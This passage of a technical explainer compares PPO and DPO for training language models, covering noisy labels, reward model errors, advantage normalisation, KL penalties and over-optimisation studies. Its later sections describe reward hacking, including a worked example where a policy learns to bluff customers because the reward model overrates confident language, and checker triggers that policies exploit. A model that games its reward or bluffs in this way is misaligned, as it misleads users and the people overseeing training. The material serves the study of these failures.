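DPO's loss depends only on the two responses in the comparison. Once the rejected response has zero probability, the loss can't fall any further, wherever the policy puts the remaining probability. PPO's objective covers every response the policy might write, and its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy puts any probability on a response that the reference policy never gives.

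The example proves that DPO's loss permits a bad policy, but it doesn't show that training usually produces one. Real language models also give every response at least a tiny probability, so the KL penalty on an unfamiliar response is large but finite. If the reward model overrates that response by enough to outweigh the penalty, PPO will favour it too. PPO trains on responses from the current policy, but it depends on the reward model to score them accurately.

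Studies comparing PPO and DPO can easily disagree because each name covers a whole training process. Even with the same human preference data, a PPO team can choose a larger reward model or add prompts that nobody has labelled, as Ouyang and colleagues did. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* treats both choices as factors that may affect PPO's performance. A study that runs PPO with a weak reward model and few prompts therefore tests a different method from one that uses a strong reward model and many prompts.

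Tuning also matters, because a badly tuned PPO baseline makes any competitor look better, as may have happened in Ahmadian and colleagues' study. DPO has fewer parts that can go wrong, so a quick test of the two methods is likely to favour it. DPO can also be improved, for instance by sampling new responses from the trained model, collecting new comparisons and training again. This requires more labelling but removes part of the advantage PPO gets from training on fresh data. DPO is the sensible first choice for a team with a small budget and a good set of comparisons. PPO is easier to justify when a team has a reward model it trusts on new text and the budget for several failed runs.

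### How widely do developers still use PPO?

Surveys still describe PPO as the standard. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* calls it the predominant method for RLHF, citing InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun call it an important baseline in open-source work, citing Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. These examples are better evidence of PPO's historical importance than of how widely it is used now.

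Liu and colleagues attribute PPO's early dominance to its ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. But other policy gradient methods can also use a learned reward, and the KL penalty that limits long-term drift works with any of them. PPO may be popular partly because the first successful projects used it and published their settings.

More recent published recipes differ on whether to keep PPO's critic. ByteDance's *VAPO* and *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* kept it, while *DAPO*, also from 2025, built on GRPO and dropped it. All three trained on problems with checkable answers, so they don't show which optimiser ByteDance uses for human preferences. Developers of commercial models can describe their training as "reinforcement learning" without naming the algorithm, and surveys can't include methods that companies keep private. PPO's popularity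 in published research is therefore weak evidence of what today's commercial models use.

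## How much do noisy labels and reward errors disturb the updates?

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training down, because they cancel out over many responses. Systematic errors favour some kinds of response over others, so they don't cancel, and PPO learns them along with whatever the reward model gets right. Clipping limits how far either kind of error can push the policy in one round, but it limits the effect of real differences in quality in the same way.

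### How often labellers and reward models get it wrong

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each labeller picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 73% agreement implies $p$ is about 0.84. Under these assumptions, even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers.

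It is generous to assume that labellers make independent errors and that all disagreement is error. Labellers can share a bad habit, such as checking summaries for copied sentences, and then agree on the wrong answer. Some disagreement also reflects different preferences. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as heterogeneous as well as noisy, and a single score can't represent two groups who want different things.

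Newer reward models can do better on held-out data. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained one on 38,500 comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset and reached 85% accuracy. But held-out comparisons usually involve responses from models other than the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of responses, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. A reward model trained on other models' responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs from those models, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was going to train, where guessing would give 50%. Two responses from the same policy probably differ less, which makes them harder to rank.

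AI judges, which increasingly replace reward models, vary just as much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a test of 18 judges on disputed grading criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, ranged from 56% to 85%.

### Which errors cancel out

Suppose a response's score is its true quality $q_i$ plus an error $\varepsilon_i$. The plain policy gradient estimated from $N$ responses is

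$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i + \varepsilon_i - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. If the errors average zero and are independent of the responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = 0$$

so the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does make each estimate less precise. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \log \pi_\theta\|^2 / N$ to the variance, and four times as many responses halve its typical size. A small learning rate has a similar effect, because it spreads the learning over more batches.

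An error that depends on the response behaves differently. If the error is a function $e(x,y)$, its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x,y)\big]$$

which is the direction that increases the average error. If a reward model gives every reply with a bulleted list 0.3 points too many, PPO learns to write bulleted lists, and sampling a million more replies only estimates that direction more precisely.

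During PPO training, nearly all of a reward model's errors are systematic, because a frozen model gives the same response the same score every time. This is true even of errors that began as random slips by labellers. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed at random. A response with a two-point lead should win 88% of comparisons, but it wins only 80% in the data, and a reward model fitted to those labels gives it a lead of only 1.4 points. The ranking would still be right with unlimited comparisons, but with a limited number the slips don't fully cancel, and the reward model may score some accidental feature too highly. Collecting more comparisons can correct this bias, but sampling more responses from the policy can't. If all the labellers share the bias, more comparisons from them won't correct it either.

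### How normalisation enlarges small errors

Many implementations divide advantages by their standard deviation. GRPO does this within each group of responses to the same prompt. Take four equally good replies whose scores differ only by noise of 0.1, and compare them with four replies that really do differ:

| Scores | Advantages after subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
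|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 (noise) | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 (real differences) | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

After division, the noise has the same influence on the policy as a real difference of two points. PPO usually normalises advantages over the whole batch, which partly protects against this. If scores elsewhere in the batch have a standard deviation of about 1, the four equal replies keep advantages of about 0.1. The protection weakens as the policy improves and most of its replies become about equally good.

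Clipping doesn't correct this, because it applies the same limit whether the difference in reward reflects noise or real quality. Later rounds can undo noise that changes each time, but not a constant preference. If the difference of 0.1 comes from a reward model that slightly prefers longer replies, normalisation can amplify that preference so much that ten rounds at the upper clipping limit multiply a token's probability by about six.

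### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas the size of the plain policy gradient depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives four replies 2.003, 2.002, 2.001 and 2.000 points may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

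$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the policy at the start. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score. It applies to any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and its constant depends on the KL penalty, the response length and the network. It also gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

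For a simpler policy, where every possible response has its own adjustable score, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate reward model in the proof succeeds because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all normalised to a common scale. They mixed pairs of the policy's own responses with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in different proportions:

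| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of the ground-truth reward ranked every pair correctly, but it improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, quality under the learned models levelled off sooner than under the ground truth and sometimes fell.

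Across six reward models (five learned ones and the compressed ground truth), reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain in true quality, and a combination of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. The sample is small, and the team built the compressed model to demonstrate this effect. Accuracy still matters. In a test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

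These experiments used RLOO and GRPO, not PPO. PPO's normalisation would restore some of the gradient lost when scores are compressed, but it would amplify any noise by the same factor. It also would not stop the KL penalty from outweighing scores that are close together.

Lv and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reward models of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy, and had GPT-4o compare the results on 200 prompts. Training with the 85% reward model gave a net advantage of 25 percentage points over training with the 65% one. Its advantage over the 75% one was 4 points, which is well within chance for 200 prompts. The reward scores also varied less as accuracy fell, with variances of 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from wrong rankings and how much from scores that were too close together.

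### What happens when researchers add noise

Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward model's scores. For comparison, scores for replies from their trained Llama models had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The experiment compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the model on the best one, and did not include PPO. The noise lowered the reward under both methods, but RAFT lost far more than RLOO when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or 5.

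RAFT is more fragile than RLOO because it uses only the ranking of the replies. If one reply is truly two points better and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3, the worse reply ranks first 32% of the time, and RAFT then trains the model to imitate it. RLOO's advantages also have the wrong sign in those cases, but the gap between the two scores still averages two points over many draws.

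When a checker gives only 0 or 1, noise shrinks the average gap. Let $\rho_+$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho_-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Right answers then earn $1-\rho_-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho_+$, a gap of

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses GRPO-style training under such errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the policy learns more slowly when $J$ is small but positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments on code generation broadly matched this, although accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

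PPO can tolerate a lot of this noise. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using PPO with no KL penalty, and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of mathematics questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. The model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. With 50% of questions reversed, it learned nothing useful. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant and, according to Gupta and Joshi, collapsed at 30% noise.

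Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70% before the responses grew too long to finish. This result fits their explanation but weakens the evidence for noise tolerance. If a reward that ignores correctness produces nearly the same accuracy as a correct reward, MATH-500 is a poor test of how much correctness matters for this model.

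The damage also depends on whether errors affect whole groups of responses or individual ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than 2 points when they reversed the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when they reversed only 10% of individual responses. Lv and colleagues had expected individual errors to matter less. Normalisation may explain the result. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change. Reversing just one reward gives that correct response an advantage of about −2.6.

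El Mansouri and colleagues reversed individual rewards at random while training with a KL penalty but no clipping, and scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short follow-up test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points. This suggests that clipping reduces the harm from random errors, though a single short test is weak evidence for a general claim.

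The rate of a systematic error does not reliably predict its effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger. With the trigger "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because using it earned too little reward. An error that is rare before training can therefore still ruin the policy if the policy can learn to trigger it, and this is how over-optimisation of a fixed reward model begins.

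### Can random rewards improve a model?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain is unexpected because purely random rewards give no response a higher expected advantage than any other, so training on them should teach the model nothing.

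The proposed explanation is a bias created by clipping. In a plain policy gradient, updates from random rewards would cancel on average. But the fixed clipping range gives likely tokens more room to rise than unlikely ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. That habit apparently helped on the test, while Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from the same training.

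Other researchers doubt that the gain was real. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. As Gupta and Joshi report, the model could complete 55% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean test only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the scores that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, gave for untrained models, after checking them against official or standardised results. If an unsuitable prompt makes the untrained model look worse than it is, training can seem to improve reasoning when it has only fixed the format of the answers.

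Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that random rewards can help but reject clipping bias as the explanation. They derive an upper limit on that bias and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything. They argue that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, and that lower entropy isn't enough to raise accuracy. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain.

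Their limit assumes that every token keeps some minimum probability, and one of its constants is inversely proportional to that minimum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the constant exceeds 200,000, so the limit is informative only for extremely small steps.

Both teams agree that clipping under random rewards makes the policy's likely outputs even more likely, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that clipping lowers entropy even under random rewards. Zero-mean noise therefore isn't completely harmless to PPO. The teams disagree about whether this effect improves the policy's answers.

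The dispute also affects how far other noise experiments generalise. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. High tolerance for bad rewards may partly reflect what those models learned in pretraining, so other models could be much more sensitive.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest way to reduce random labelling errors is to have more people label each item. If each labeller is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 93% of the time, at three times the cost. A majority vote does not correct biases that the labellers share.

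Reward model ensembles apply the same idea to scores, by averaging several models. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Averaging more reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. The survey's best measurements of this come from AI judges. Nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44 between their errors. Averaging them would reduce the typical error by about 30%, whereas averaging nine independent judges would reduce it by two thirds. In that study, more careful ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another study combined votes more successfully, but neither trained a policy with the combined judges. Razin and colleagues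 suggest that using several reward models may also help because they are less likely to all give the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

Filtering out unreliable scores has had mixed results. When only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based verifier approved were correct, using its verdicts as soft weights beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using them to discard answers did harm. Rechecking answers can be more useful than discarding them. TinyV, a small verifier that rechecks answers rejected by a rule, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Its rate of wrong acceptances is unknown, and these errors are more dangerous than wrong rejections.

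Noise-corrected objectives adjust the reward for known error rates. For a score $\tilde{r}$ of 0 or 1, the correction is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_+}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, correcting for these error rates changes the score for an acceptance from 1 to 1.6 and the score for a rejection from 0 to −0.4. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, but the random variation in the scores doubles. Normalising the advantages afterwards cancels the correction, because the correction only subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another. Researchers therefore apply the correction after normalising.

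A related correction, which needs only the rate of wrong rejections, raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers injected the errors. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule. With reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated on labelled data, corrections gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics. The corrections failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied, and only rechecking the reference answers helped.

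To correct for errors in preference rewards, Lv and colleagues added a small bonus for reasoning phrases in the text before the answer when their reward model gave a response a low score. Without the bonus, the policy trained with the 65% accurate reward model trailed the one trained with the 85% accurate model by 25 points. With it, the gap was 8 points. The bonus is also a systematic error, since it rewards the phrases whether or not the reasoning is sound. It caused no collapse at a weight of 0.1, although training on the phrases alone had eventually made the responses too long to finish.

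## Can a smooth training run still end in reward hacking?

A smooth training run can still end in reward hacking, where the policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The score can rise in small, regular steps while the answers get worse, because clipping limits the size of each update but doesn't affect whether the reward favors better answers. The KL penalty gives some protection by limiting the policy's total distance from the reference policy. In the most detailed experiments, though, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, and better reward models did more to raise the quality that training could reach.

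### Why small steps don't help

Clipping compares the new policy only with the one that generated the latest batch, so if the reward model overrates a phrase, clipping slows the phrase's spread but doesn't stop it. The KL penalty is measured from the fixed reference policy, so it grows as the phrase spreads and can eventually outweigh the extra reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models using PPO without a KL penalty and found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance moved, so the policy moved away at a steady pace. If the updates had pointed in random directions, the divergence would have grown only in proportion to the number of steps. PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift,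 according to the paper, but a policy that drifts slowly towards a flaw in the reward model still reaches it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

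Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy weights each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$.

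Suppose a model can give a customer either a careful answer or a bluff. The careful answer has a true quality of 1 and the bluff a true quality of 0. The reward model scores the careful answer correctly, at 1, but overrates confident language and gives the bluff 1.5. The reference policy bluffs 1% of the time. The odds of a bluff under the best policy are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bluff})}{\pi^*(\text{careful})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\;e^{0.5/\beta}$$

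| β | Chance of a bluff | Average score | Average true quality | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.30 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 1.50 | 0.004 | 4.6 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 turns an occasional fault into the usual answer. The average score rises in every row, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress. PPO may not reach the optimum in practice, as Ziegler and colleagues found with GPT-2, but training moves the policy towards it.

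In this example, quality falls from the start because the only alternative to the careful answer is worse. With more responses, quality can rise before it falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three responses with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and reward scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response has the highest score, but it is rare at first. If the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% (invented here for illustration), average quality starts at 0.75. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy has mostly replaced the middling response with the good one, and average quality is 0.87. At $\beta = 0.005$, the worst response has a probability of 52%, and average quality falls to 0.64.

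*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward doesn't by itself cause quality to rise and then fall. For example, adding the same constant to every score makes all the scores wrong but leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among sampled responses, in which quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the responses that optimisation favours.

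### What people saw in the summaries

Early evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who used PPO to train policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL coefficient. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually labellers liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

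One policy had moved 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the project's final policies. Its summaries still gave the gist of each post, but they were long and oddly alike. The published examples repeat misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise", have a string of question marks in the middle, and often end with a plea for help.

Rewards that don't come from a learned model can fail in the same way. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward model. A measure can also stop being useful when the text it scores changes. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised model but only about 50% of pairs from the PPO model, which is no better than guessing.

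### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

Mapping this curve in detail would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

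Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For policies trained with PPO, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but it predicted scores at larger distances well.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, or a KL divergence of $e^{2(a/b-1)}$. The predicted gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times that divergence. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $b$, moving from 20 nats to 55 when $b$ drops from 0.40 times $a$ to a third of $a$.

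Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed nearly the same, so a better reward model allowed the policy to move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not change it.

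Making the policy larger did not make it better at exploiting the proxy. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The difference between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both.

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, followed a slightly different curve and used far less KL divergence than PPO for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-N is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for PPO.

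When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which is why they compare it to early stopping. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

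### Why the gold score falls

Random error isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the proxy score rises by $x$, the gold score rises on average by

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

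Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and PPO then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons. The team had seen such very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments. They also thought that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

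The gold model is the main weakness of the experiment. It and the proxies are all GPT-3 models trained in similar ways, and the paper acknowledges that correlation between reward models might keep the results from applying to people. Errors that the gold model and a proxy share would go unnoticed, so over-optimisation could be worse than these curves suggest. The set-up also doesn't account for labellers who might choose responses they wouldn't want on reflection. Later accounts sometimes overlook this limit, as when *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the gold scores as human preferences.

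### What later studies confirm and revise

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula for PPO also fit those results, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Clipping, the critic and other parts of PPO therefore can't be the only cause of over-optimisation.

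The least settled question in the 2022 study was how much each additional human comparison is worth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a theoretical answer. They assume that true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ and the reward rests on $M$ comparisons, the average gain in quality is at most

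$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, only more data can raise this limit, and the effect of more data is slow. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 9%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ for 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ for 80%, and $M$ for 57%. The results clearly show slow growth, but for this proxy they are too close to favor either logarithmic formula. The pattern was similar when random noise changed a third of the labels.

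Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training policies. This limits the KL divergence to about 9 nats, less than that of Stiennon and colleagues' final PPO policies. The results therefore confirm the trend for an idealised version of training with a KL penalty, but provide little evidence about PPO at larger divergences. None of their labels came from people either.

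A run from 2026 suggests that quality can fall after very little movement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and checked its answers against known ones at three early checkpoints:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The accuracy figures come from 84 questions, so each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but a larger test after training showed an even bigger drop in accuracy. GRPO software often reports KL divergence per token. If these figures are per token, the divergence for a 300-token answer was about 2 nats by step 45. That is still small compared with the divergence of the PPO summaries that people liked, so a KL value that was safe on one task is a poor guide to another.

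### Rare responses with extreme scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model gives a few responses enormous scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the reward into true quality plus an error and ask how the chance of an extreme reward shrinks as the reward grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

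$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

They prove that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from that policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always answers normally but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high reward.

To see how this works, suppose a policy wants no change in its ordinary answers but adds at least 10 points to its average reward. It can do so by producing a response that scores over 1,000 points 1% of the time, or one that scores over 100,000 points 0.01% of the time. The table shows the approximate KL divergence when the chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-x}$, which isn't:

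| Score of the exploit | How often | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, more extreme exploits require less KL divergence, whereas with an exponential tail the required divergence stays at about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the KL penalty could therefore be almost zero while the average reward was very high and the answers were no better than before training.

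If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, true quality under the best policy increases without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. If the reward model made errors only on responses of ordinary quality, for example, extreme scores would come almost entirely from ordinary responses that it overrates, and stronger optimisation would select those instead of excellent ones.

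Real reward models don't seem to meet the condition for catastrophic failure. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

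This evidence is about the reward's distribution and only indirectly about its errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that PPO finds them. PPO learns from responses that it samples, and under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, a score over 1,000 would appear once in a billion responses at the start of training. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in the 2022 experiments probably came from a link between error and quality rather than from heavy tails. Rewards outside language can be more dangerous because some, such as financial returns, are known to be heavy-tailed.

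### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it also limits learning. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a policy limited to 2 nats can gain at most two standard deviations of quality, even with a perfect reward model. A gain of four standard deviations takes at least 8 nats. If there are enough comparisons to support a larger change in the policy, a stricter limit gives up some possible improvement.

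The formula suggests a KL limit proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, which would support at most 12 nats if every response were relevant to every prompt. Their successful policies moved further than that. This is consistent with the formula, because much of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, but it means the formula can't yet be used to set the limit for a PPO run.

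InstructGPT's results support the objection, because strengthening the penalty reduced the reward considerably without fully restoring the lost reading skills. The 2022 finding also supports it. If the penalty doesn't improve quality at any given distance from the reference policy, a team that can measure quality reliably could train without it and keep the best checkpoint. The penalty is more useful to a team that can't measure quality often, because it limits how far the policy moves even when nobody is checking. That protection disappears if the team keeps resetting the reference policy. The argument for dropping the penalty is even stronger when a program checks the answers reliably, as in DAPO.

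### Long answers and other exploits

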